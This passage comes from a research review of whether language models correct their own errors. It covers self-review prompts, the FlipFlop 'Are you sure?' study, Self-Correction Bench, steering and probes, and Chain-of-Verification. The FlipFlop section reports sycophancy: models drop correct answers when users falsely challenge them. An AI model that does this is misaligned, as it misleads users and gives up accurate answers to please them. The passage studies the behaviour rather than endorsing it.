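| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Find problems | 39.2% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 617 → 621 |
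| | Neutral | 18.9% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 617 → 632 |

GPT-4 Turbo had only 11 wrong answers, so its release and repair rates are very rough. In every row pair, the neutral wording lowers the harm rate but also the repair rate. Under neutral wording, GPT-3.5 kept 283 of its 295 wrong answers on GSM8K. It did slightly better when told to find problems.

A model can abandon many wrong answers without correcting them. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, was told to find problems in its GSM8K answers, it abandoned 275 of its 702 wrong answers but replaced 224 of those with another wrong answer.

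Temperature seems to matter less than wording. When the first answers were held fixed and the wording was neutral, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose 0.1 points at temperature zero and fell 2.4 points at temperature one. With the "find problems" wording, it fell 7.6 points even at temperature zero. GPT-4 Turbo showed no clear trend. Huang and colleagues had run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, and both still lost accuracy.

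The order of the verdict and the reasons in a review may also matter. Liu and colleagues compared the two orders for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA when the first answer came without reasoning. Accuracy fell from 75.35% to 74.77% when the review gave its verdict first, and rose to 75.92% when it gave its reasons first. Each change was only seven questions, too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the snowballing experiment, where models answered first and then justified whatever they had said. A model that opens its review with "Yes, the answer is correct" can go on to justify that verdict too.

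The paper's larger gains deserve some suspicion. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but the much smaller 3B model scored 85.2% on its first answers. The 14B model's first answers were probably worse than it could have produced, which made them easy to improve. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 CommonSenseQA questions. At temperature zero it rose from 81% to 84.5%, but its first answers at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 already scored between 84.5% and 86.5%.

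The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both tested the same version of GPT-4 Turbo on 200 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues also tried a milder request, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", and the model went from 183 right answers to 182. With Liu and colleagues' neutral wording, it went from 189 to 190. For this model, the dispute over whether intrinsic self-correction exists therefore rests on a change of one question in 200 in each direction. The Llama-2 results are harder to reconcile, because the milder request still cut that model's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 64% to 24% after one round. Wording explains much of the accuracy loss in Huang and colleagues' results, but weak models can do badly with a mild request too.

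Neither paper shows a large benefit. A one-point gain from three calls is poor when a vote over three answers gained GPT-3.5 almost six points.

### Over-correction and the FlipFlop experiment

Pressing a model to change its mind does damage for a simple reason. Suppose a request makes the model change a share c of its answers, picked at random, and that each question has k options. If the accuracy is a, the model spoils a share ca of all answers and repairs c(1 − a)/(k − 1). Accuracy then falls whenever

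a > (1 − a)/(k − 1), which simplifies to a > 1/k.

Liu and colleagues prove that any model that does better than guessing becomes less accurate if it changes its answers at random, and they blame biased prompts for such changes.

By their counts, GPT-3.5 changed 224 of its CommonSenseQA answers when told to find problems, and the changes were close to random. It spoiled 149 right answers and repaired 32 wrong ones, while random changes would have spoiled about 170 and repaired about 13. When the request was worded neutrally, the model changed only 40 answers, and a much larger share of those had been wrong to begin with. It spoiled 11 and repaired 12, while random changes would have spoiled about 30 and repaired about 2.

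*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect in ordinary conversation and called it the FlipFlop effect. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, such as recognising logical fallacies or choosing the right answer in a science exam. A simulated user then challenged each answer, whether it was right or wrong. If the model's reply neither confirmed nor changed the answer, the user asked for a final one. Over 67,640 runs, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and all ten became less accurate, by an average of 17 percentage points.

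| Challenge | Right answers changed (harm rate) | Wrong answers changed (release rate) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 points |
| The user has a PhD in linguistics and doubts it | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 points |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 points |
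| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 points |

Only the first two challenges test intrinsic self-correction. The others assert or imply that the answer is wrong, which is external feedback, and this feedback is false whenever the answer was right. Many models accept such statements because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The question "Are you sure?" did about a third as much damage on its own as it did when preceded by "I don't think so". Half of the first answers also had ten words or fewer, so the models had little reasoning to re-examine.

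GPT-4 was among the steadiest models. It started at 88.4% accuracy and, averaged over the challenges, changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, it would have gained only about 3.5 percentage points and lost about 9. Laban and colleagues measured a net loss of 6.4 points.

All ten models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so a change of answer reveals some uncertainty, but it is only weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. If a model starts at 75% accuracy and reacts to "Are you sure?" at the average rates in the table, about two thirds of the answers it changes were right to begin with. A user who sees the answer change has no good reason to prefer the second version, and should look it up or ask again in a new conversation.

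### Tasks where checking is easier than answering

Self-correction assumes that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, which covers work up to May 2024, concludes that this holds only for certain tasks. For tasks in general, it found no convincing case of a model that corrected its best first answers using only its own feedback. The apparent successes had used the answer key or a weak prompt for the first answer. In the Self-Refine experiments, some of the worked examples for the first answer had wrong labels, while those for the correction were sound.

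The survey also says that experimenters should use strong prompts for the correction step before they report that self-correction fails. Liu and colleagues demanded essentially the same of Huang and colleagues.

The exceptions are tasks whose answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four given numbers into 24 by basic arithmetic. Finding the combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. A sentence that has to contain five given words is just as easy to check. So is a list, such as politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. According to the survey, the main obstacle in other tasks is producing reliable feedback. Models can generally improve an answer when they receive good feedback from, for example, a program that runs their code.

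GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 = 9677 is also easy to check, since one multiplication refutes it, but GPT-4 was answering whether 9677 is prime, which is harder to check. A review could therefore lead GPT-4 to withdraw the factorisation and then offer a different false one.

Bias is another apparent exception. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B questions about two people from different social groups, where the text did not reveal which of them the question was about. After five rounds of instructions to avoid stereotypes, the share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% for age and from 69.4% to 88.1% for disability. But the instructions named the fault to avoid, and the right answer was always that one can't tell, so the model could improve without examining its earlier answer.

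In a further test, the same researchers showed Mistral-7B two of its own texts and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than it had succeeded in making its texts less toxic. For four of the six kinds of bias they examined, the correction process also made the model worse at naming the stereotyped group. These results suggest that an instruction can change what a model writes even when the model can't identify what was wrong.

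### Tests on newer models

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and often check and revise it along the way. Asking them to review the answer then repeats work they have already done. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) uses a benchmark called CorrectBench to compare correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. It reports that correction improved accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that reasoning models gained little and took much longer. It is hard to attribute the gains to intrinsic self-correction, because the benchmark also includes methods that use outside information and models trained to correct themselves.

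Results are less favourable when models can use only their own resources to check an answer. GPT-5 lost accuracy in Liu and Meng's experiment, and Zhang also measured many losses. Zhang included several reasoning models, but notes that this tests the effect of one more revision after their usual deliberation, not the effect of training a model to reason.

Yang and colleagues found that accuracy levels off over repeated rounds of checking. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same for both text and image models, and attributes it to falling uncertainty. If a model has committed to a false claim, further rounds may make it more certain of an answer that is still wrong.

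*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the first error in a student's solution even when they are given the correct solution. The models did not make these errors themselves, so the result again points to weak error detection rather than commitment to their own earlier answers.

The 2023 criticisms of method apply to any model, but the size of Llama-2's accuracy drop on CommonSenseQA and the flip rates of the ten models in the FlipFlop experiment are poor guides to how current models behave.

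## Triggering a correction with an inserted word, a changed speaker or activation steering

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested three ways to trigger a correction while leaving the false claim in the context, without adding a message that asks for a review. The first adds a word such as "Wait" directly after the claim and lets the model continue from there. The second presents the claim as something the user wrote. The third, activation steering, requires access to the model's internals and alters the numbers the model computes while it reads the claim.

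### The same error in the model's turn and in the user's

The text a chat model receives contains special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Tsui used these markers to place the same error in either the model's turn or the user's. In the simplest example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes, and the error was "The answer is 3". The model stopped there without correcting the error when it was in the model's own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the error followed the question in the user's message.

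Tsui measures the gap with a score called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's turn)

An error counts as corrected if the model reaches the right final answer. On one set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the errors in the user's turn and 1.9% of those in its own, so its blind spot score was 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 97.1%. A score of zero means that the model corrected errors equally often in both turns. Tsui also assigns zero if the model corrects nothing in the user's turn.

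Because the blind spot score is a ratio, it can be high even when the model rarely corrects errors in either position. On a harder set, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 88.9%, but it corrected only 18.1% of the errors in the user's turn and 2.0% of those in its own.

The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or name the wrong one of two numbers.
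- GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into each, such as a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or a slip in calculation, and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC contains 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with errors that language models had really made.

Tsui tested 14 open models that either had no special training in long reasoning or had long reasoning switched off. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. Every answer started with a planted error, and the table shows the average rate at which the models corrected these errors, including when Tsui added a correction marker, a word that tends to precede a change of course.

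| Condition | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Outside mathematics, four of the models also had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking tasks, for which Tsui reused the flawed PaLM 2 solutions that Tyen and colleagues had collected.

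Few closed models let a developer write the beginning of their reply, so Tsui tested only two. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 65.5% of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn but only 42.7% of the trivial ones, although it corrected 99.7% of the trivial ones in the user's turn. This may be because a trivial error such as "The answer is 3" looks like a finished reply, so the model can stop there.

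Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median example contains no correction markers in five widely used fine-tuning datasets, but 170 in OpenThoughts3, a dataset of text from reasoning models. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a similar source, the model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. The share of GSM8K-SC errors it corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the errors were in its own turn, though it fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when they were in the user's turn.

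### Adding "Wait"

A developer can use this method by removing the end-of-turn marker from the model's reply, adding "Wait" and letting the model continue. Users of ordinary chat applications usually can't do this, because the applications accept text only as user messages.

Inserting "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. This average somewhat overstates the improvement, because some models corrected more errors after "Wait" than when the error was in the user's turn. Their blind spots are negative, which offsets the failures of other models. On PRM800K-SC, for example, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 46.0% of errors after "Wait" and 35.9% in the user's turn, while phi-4 corrected 32.8% after "Wait" and 71.4% in the user's turn. The published accuracies imply that the average blind spot on this set fell from about 69% to 17%.

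Tsui added "Wait" only to wrong answers, so the benchmark doesn't measure the harm rate, which is how often the word spoils right answers. It might spoil some because, like a request to "find problems", it suggests that something is wrong. On PRM800K-SC, "Wait" repaired 50.4% of errors. At that rate, by the break-even condition, adding it to every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than 5.6% of the right answers.

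### Presenting the answer as the user's

Relabelling the speaker needs less access to the model. A developer can move the text into a user message, and an ordinary user can paste the question and answer into a new conversation, which also serves as a simple review by a new session. On both mathematical sets, the models corrected more errors after relabelling than after "Wait".

The change of speaker may not be what helps. Moving an error to the user's message also gives the model a new turn in which it has to reply. Tsui points out that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation, and therefore makes no claim about whether models recognise their own authorship. The benchmark also contains no correct answers in the user's turn, so it doesn't test whether models are more critical of everything a user submits. If they are, relabelling would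 also lead them to "correct" answers that were already right.

### Steering along the conversational-role direction

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Between layers, it represents the token and its context as a vector, a long list of numbers, in what researchers call the residual stream. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to this one while the model runs, without changing the input text.

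Tsui obtained the steering vector by comparing the two positions of an error:

1. Run the model on each error twice, once with the error in the model's turn and once in the user's, and record the residual-stream vector at the last token of the error.
2. Subtract the user-turn vector from the model-turn vector for each error, and average the differences: d = (1/N) Σ (h_model − h_user).
3. Put an error back in the model's turn. At layer 13, replace the vector h at the last token of the error with h − s·d, where s is the chosen strength.

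The two texts differ only in whose turn contains the error, so d mainly captures how the model represents that difference. Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Subtracting d makes the model's internal state more like what it would be if the user had written the error.

| Llama-3.1-8B | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 13.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
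| Steered with d, strength 3 | 48.6% | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| Steered with a random vector of equal length | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Error in the user's turn | 79.7% | 65.2% | 18.1% |

The random vector did not help, so the gain doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. Tsui computed d from GSM8K-SC alone, but it also worked on the other two sets, so it isn't tied to one type of question. Steering helped less than moving the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the only other model Tsui steered, it helped on both mathematical sets, but on the trivial questions the result was no clearer than with a random vector. Stronger steering can also lower the score. At strength 5, Llama's score on the trivial questions dropped to 27.3%, and the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens its own turn before it corrected the error.

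"Wait" seems to work differently. Tsui measured how far the word moves the model's internal state along d and found a shift equivalent to a steering strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, far too small to explain the word's effect. Tsui suggests that models learn in pretraining that such words usually come before a second look at something, but hasn't tested this.

### Errors the models made themselves

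All these gains come from errors that someone else put into the model's turn. Tsui also took errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. The models corrected 6.1% to 9.9% of these errors on mathematics problems from one collection. On a second collection, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 4.3% of its mathematical errors and 10.8% of its factual ones, and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of its factual errors.

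Problem difficulty may help explain the contrast with Llama's 65.2% on GSM8K-SC. GPT-4.1 planted the GSM8K-SC errors in school problems, most of which Llama could solve, whereas a model's own errors cluster in the questions it finds hard. When Tsui left out two sources of olympiad-level problems, the models corrected between 10.5% and 12.5% of their mathematical errors, which suggests that difficulty accounts for part of the gap but probably not most of it.

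Tsui regards the 4.3% to 10.8% as the minimum share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. This minimum is uncertain because a second attempt at any question sometimes succeeds by chance, and the confidence interval for Qwen's factual errors runs from about 0.2% to 10.4%. The models may have been unable to correct the remaining errors under any condition. But a model may also overlook a mistake in a problem it would have solved correctly from scratch, so a clean baseline is needed to measure how many of these errors reflect missing knowledge.

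The 64.5% blind spot therefore shows that commitment can be strong even when a model has the knowledge to correct an error, but it doesn't measure how often models fail to use what they know. If a model is right 90% of the time and relabelling repairs between 4.3% and 10.8% of its wrong answers, relabelling every answer would be justified only if it made fewer than about 0.5% to 1.2% of the right answers wrong.

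### Retraction and the model's internal "belief"

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied errors that models make despite having the knowledge to recognize them. For instance, they asked for a politician born in New York City. If the model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born, and kept the wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. They then put the answer back in the model's turn and let the model continue. They counted a retraction whenever the model acknowledged, without being asked, that the answer didn't fit the question, even if it didn't give a better one.

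Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions, Olmo2-7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 11.2%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53.0%. On a second set, which asked for a child of a celebrity's named parent, none of the three smaller models retracted more than 15%. These low rates are better evidence of commitment than the results from Tsui's planted errors, because the models had produced the wrong answers themselves and could state the facts that contradicted them. They may still have been unable to name a politician who did fit.

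To find out what distinguishes the retracted answers, Yang and Jia used other question sets to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is true from the model's activations just after it. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at identifying correct answers but better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Yang and Jia call what it measures the model's momentary belief. In this sense, a model can represent an answer as true while giving it, even if its replies to separate questions imply that the answer is false. Three measures of uncertainty predicted retraction hardly better than chance.

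They then steered the models with the average difference between the internal states for true and false answers. Subtracting this vector at the last token of an answer pushes the model towards treating the answer as false, and adding it pushes the model towards treating it as true. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the birthplace questions. The figures for right answers follow from the published precision and recall, assuming that half of the 1,202 test answers were right.

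| Intervention | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% |
| Adding "is" after the answer | 57% | 12% |
| Steering towards "false" | 93% | 87% |
| Steering towards "true" | 1% | 0% |
| Steering chosen by a second probe | 74% | 18% |

Steering towards "false" shows that this internal state influences retraction, but it's almost useless for correction because the model also retracts nearly all of its right answers. Yang and Jia got much better results when a second probe first judged whether each answer was right. They trained that probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, so the method requires many answers that someone has already checked.

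Part of the benefit of "Wait" may come from preventing the model from stopping, as the result for "is" suggests. Without an added word, Llama ended its reply straight after the name in 74% of cases. After "Hillary Clinton is", it had to go on, and it retracted more than twice as many wrong answers, although "is" expresses no doubt. The effect of "is" isn't reliable, since it made almost no difference to Llama on the celebrity questions.

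An inserted word can also make a model retract correct answers. If the retraction rates for "is" held for a model that was right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers it would retract about 57 of the 100 wrong ones and about 110 of the 900 right ones, so most of its retractions would be mistaken.

Yang and Jia also tried steering on 188 school mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong. GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token, and they steered the model at that token and the nine before it. Steering towards "false" led to the right final answer in 37.8% of cases, but steering towards "true" did too in 17.6%, so nearly half of the repairs may have come from disturbing the calculation at the right place, regardless of the steering direction. As in the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, something other than the model had to find the mistake.

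### Whether reasoning models change their first answer

Reasoning models learn in training to write correction markers, and often use them before giving a final answer. When Tsui planted errors in their turns, most had a small blind spot, and some had a negative one. On GSM8K-SC, QwQ-32B continued with "Wait" 72.5% of the time. Adding "Wait" to the turns of ordinary models closed much of the gap. Averaged over the three sets, it raised the share of errors DeepSeek-V3 corrected from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off went from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with thinking on.

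A model can have a small blind spot and still leave many errors uncorrected. On PRM800K-SC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a blind spot of only 0.5%, because it corrected about 49% of the errors whether they appeared in the user's message or in its own response.

A reasoning model's visible rechecking may also correct fewer errors than it appears to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find each possible answer in a solution, then compared it with the next. In over 90% of cases, the model either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases. The final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones, although the text after the first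 answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

Many of the first answers were right and needed no change, so these figures don't show that the models rarely correct their errors. The share of wrong answers that the models later correct is more informative. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it continued. Continuing therefore corrected, on balance, about a fifth of the wrong first answers. The true share may be smaller, because the program that detected the first answer could sometimes have stopped the model too early.

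Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on solutions with more or fewer of these second looks. Training on more of them raised accuracy by about four points, almost entirely because the models' first answers improved. Raising the share of training solutions in which a wrong answer became right, from none to all, didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. Every version of Llama-3.1-8B followed a wrong answer with a right one only 5% to 6% of the time. Tsui's trained version of the same model did far better on the planted GSM8K-SC errors, although those problems were easier.

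### Recovering from false reasoning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared recovery with a clean baseline. They inserted text that led to a wrong answer at the start of the hidden reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill models (7 to 70 billion parameters), then let the models continue. Some of this text was an incorrect solution to the right question, and some was a solution to a slightly different question. A smaller model of the same family had written the incorrect solutions, so these were planted errors too, though in a style familiar to the models.

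All the models averaged above 70% accuracy without the planted false reasoning, and accuracy fell sharply with it. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a complete false solution raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but to at most about half the level without the false reasoning. An explicit instruction to spot and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

When asked separately whether an incorrect solution was right, the models did much worse than when they solved the same question from scratch. The same weakness may have led Tsui's models to overlook some of their own errors, even where they knew enough to answer correctly.

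Yang and colleagues also started the models' reasoning with a short passage about an unrelated question. The larger models could identify such a passage as irrelevant almost perfectly when asked, but often continued with it when it appeared in their own reasoning. The researchers inspected 30 of these failures in the 70-billion-parameter model. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once, but only checked its work on the unrelated question and didn't notice that it was solving the wrong problem.

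## Checking each claim separately in a fresh context

When a user asks for a review or a developer inserts "Wait", the false claim stays in the model's context. In factored verification, by contrast, a program turns each claim in an answer into a question, and the model answers it without seeing the original answer. This can expose a claim that the model repeats only because it has already written it, such as GPT-4's factorisation of 9677, but it seldom helps if the model never learned the fact.

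### The four steps of Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, described a procedure in which one model does all the work:

1. The model answers the user's question as usual. This is the draft.
2. The model reads the question and the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, it might ask when the war started and ended.
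3. The model answers these verification questions.
4. The model receives the draft along with the verification questions and answers, and writes a revised version.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, the model answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. The revised list keeps Trump, drops the other two and includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

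Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four variants of the third step, which differ in what the model can see. The call counts are for a single draft with n verification questions.

| Variant | What the model sees when it answers a verification question | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers to them | 3 |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers, but not the draft | 4 |
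| Factored | That one question | n + 3 |
| Factor-and-revise | That one question | 2n + 3 |

In the joint variant, the model can copy a falsehood from the draft into its verification answer. The two-step variant prevents this, but one verification answer can still influence the next. The factored variant removes that influence too. Factor-and-revise adds one more call per question, in which the model compares the original claim with the new answer and labels the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The model receives these labels when it writes the final version.

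### The results from 2023

The tests used Llama 65B, an open model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so every prompt included worked examples. The simplest test had 56 questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", and Dhuliawala and colleagues scored the answers against the database Wikidata.

| Method | Share of names that were right | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
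|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The two-step variant cut the number of wrong names by 77%, but it also cut right names by 36%, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. Most of the improvement came from checking at all, since even the joint variant cut wrong names by 67%. Hiding the draft raised the share of right names by another three to seven percentage points. The totals are small. Over all 56 lists, the drafts contained about 33 right names. The two-step variant left about 38 wrong names and the factored variant about 44, a difference too small to rank them.

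On a harder set of 55 questions, such as requests for Mexican animated horror films, the factored variant kept more correct names than the joint one. The drafts averaged 0.55 correct names per list, compared with 0.30 after the joint variant and 0.52 after the factored. The share of names that were correct rose from 12% in the drafts to 15% with the joint variant, 21% with the two-step and 22% with the factored. However, the published counts for the two-step variant imply a share of 49%, so at least one of the two-step figures must be wrong.

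The third test asked for biographies. A program with access to documents judged what share of the facts in each was supported. Multiplying that share by the average number of facts gives a rough count of true and false ones:

| Method | Facts supported | Facts per biography | True facts (approx.) | False facts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
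| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factoring scored 2.9 points higher than the joint variant, and explicitly comparing each claim with its new answer added another 7.7. Factor-and-revise, which includes this comparison, halved the number of false facts and lost about half a true fact per biography. The factored variant without the comparison lost nearly two true facts per biography.

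On lists and biographies, the method deletes false claims more often than it corrects them. The evidence for correction is better on 418 short questions that each have several correct answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. The share of correct answers that the model found rose from 38% in the drafts to 42% with the joint variant and 46% with the factored one, so the model must have added correct answers that its drafts lacked.

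Removing the model's commitment to its earlier answer can explain only part of the gain, because a verification question is also easier than the original one. Llama answered about 70% of the separate verification questions correctly, although only 17% of the names in its drafts were right. To list politicians born in Boston, a model has to recall names from a city, whereas a question about one politician's birthplace supplies the name. When Dhuliawala and colleagues gave ChatGPT a reworded version of the New York question, it named Clinton and Bloomberg again, but asking about each politician's birthplace exposed the errors.

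### Checking a summary against its sources

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, developed nearly the same method at Elicit, which makes a research assistant. They applied it to summaries of academic papers, where the model has the sources and doesn't have to rely on its memory. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the sources didn't support it, even if it was true.

The first experiment measured how well models detect hallucinations in summaries. In the HaluEval test set, each document comes with one faithful summary and one that contains a subtle hallucination. ChatGPT classified 63.3% of 4,000 summaries correctly when it listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt, and 71.2% when each claim was checked in a separate prompt. GPT-4 scored 75.5% when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary and 76.2% with separate checks, a difference that could be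 due to chance.

To judge a whole summary, George and Stuhlmüller multiplied the probabilities that its n claims were correct:

P(summary) = P(claim₁) × P(claim₂) × … × P(claimₙ)

Multiplying the claims' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent. It also makes long summaries look unreliable, because ten claims at 95% each give a product of about 60%. The individual probabilities are more useful for correction because they show which sentence needs attention.

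They then took 200 searches by Elicit's users and had models summarise eight abstracts for each. The checker compared every sentence that cited a paper with the abstracts it cited. One summary reported that a certain group of family doctors had secured shorter waiting times for their patients, but the abstract said only that the study had investigated this. Each model then revised its summaries in response to all the criticisms. The reported number of unsupported claims per summary fell from 1.26 to 0.69 for GPT-4, from 2.32 to 1.43 for Claude 2 and from 0.93 to 0.74 for ChatGPT.

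When GPT-4 instead looked for false claims in its own summary as a whole and then revised it, the number rose from 1.55 to 2.13. The paper gives 1.26 for GPT-4 elsewhere and doesn't explain why this starting value differs, so the size of the difference between the two methods is uncertain, but they changed the number in opposite directions.

The same kind of automatic checker produced both the criticisms and the final scores, so a revision could score better without becoming more accurate. George and Stuhlmüller therefore inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts themselves. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. About a third of the challenges were therefore false alarms, and a model that revises in response to all of them will delete or weaken true sentences. George and Stuhlmüller allowed for the false alarms by multiplying all their counts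 by two thirds, before and after the revision. But if a revision removes real errors first, a larger share of the remaining alarms will be false, and the true improvement may be greater than they estimated.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Separate contexts can also help a model construct an answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model related to Claude 1.3 break questions into simpler ones. To determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates a subquestion about when each band formed, gets the answers 1996 and 2004, and combines them. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer before passing the subquestion to a new context.

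They compared this with other methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In a second run, the user's message also suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Points lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | 16.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 |
| Subquestions answered in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 |
| Subquestions answered in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 |

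Splitting the question into subquestions did not protect the model on its own, because the model lost more points when it answered them in one context than it did with ordinary reasoning. Answering them in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points when nothing misleading was present, but after a wrong suggestion the model scored about 73%, compared with 65% for step-by-step reasoning. The false claim came from a user, so the result supports using fresh contexts against misleading text in general, but is only indirect evidence that they stop a model from sticking to its own earlier claims.

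Some of the damage remained because the model still saw the suggestion when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers.

Separate contexts also make the final answer depend more on the subanswers. When the experimenters planted a mistake in the reasoning, the model changed its final answer in 9.6% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 33.6% with separate contexts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues count this as an advantage because it means the written reasoning does determine the answer. But it also makes a wrong subanswer more likely to make the final answer wrong.

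### A worked example with ten claims

Suppose a draft contains ten claims, three of them false, and each separate check reaches the right verdict 85% of the time. On average, the checks catch 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 false claims and wrongly challenge 7 × 0.15 = 1.05 true ones. If the model deletes every challenged claim, an average of about six true claims and half a false one remain, and the share of true claims rises from 70% to 93%.

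Suppose that two of the three false claims are shared errors, which the model repeats in every context. They pass every check, so the method catches only 0.85 false claims. It still challenges 1.05 true ones, so more than half of its challenges are mistaken. Deleting the challenged claims raises the share of true claims only slightly, to 73%, and leaves the user with a shorter answer in which the remaining false claims have passed a check.

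For a draft with ten claims and one verification question per claim, the factored variant needs 13 calls: one for the draft, one for the questions, ten for the checks and one for the rewrite. Factor-and-revise needs 23. The checks can run at the same time, so the user doesn't wait 13 times as long, but still pays for every call. The same 13 calls could instead produce 13 independent drafts. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't compare their method with voting across that many drafts or using them in any other way, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the extra computation.

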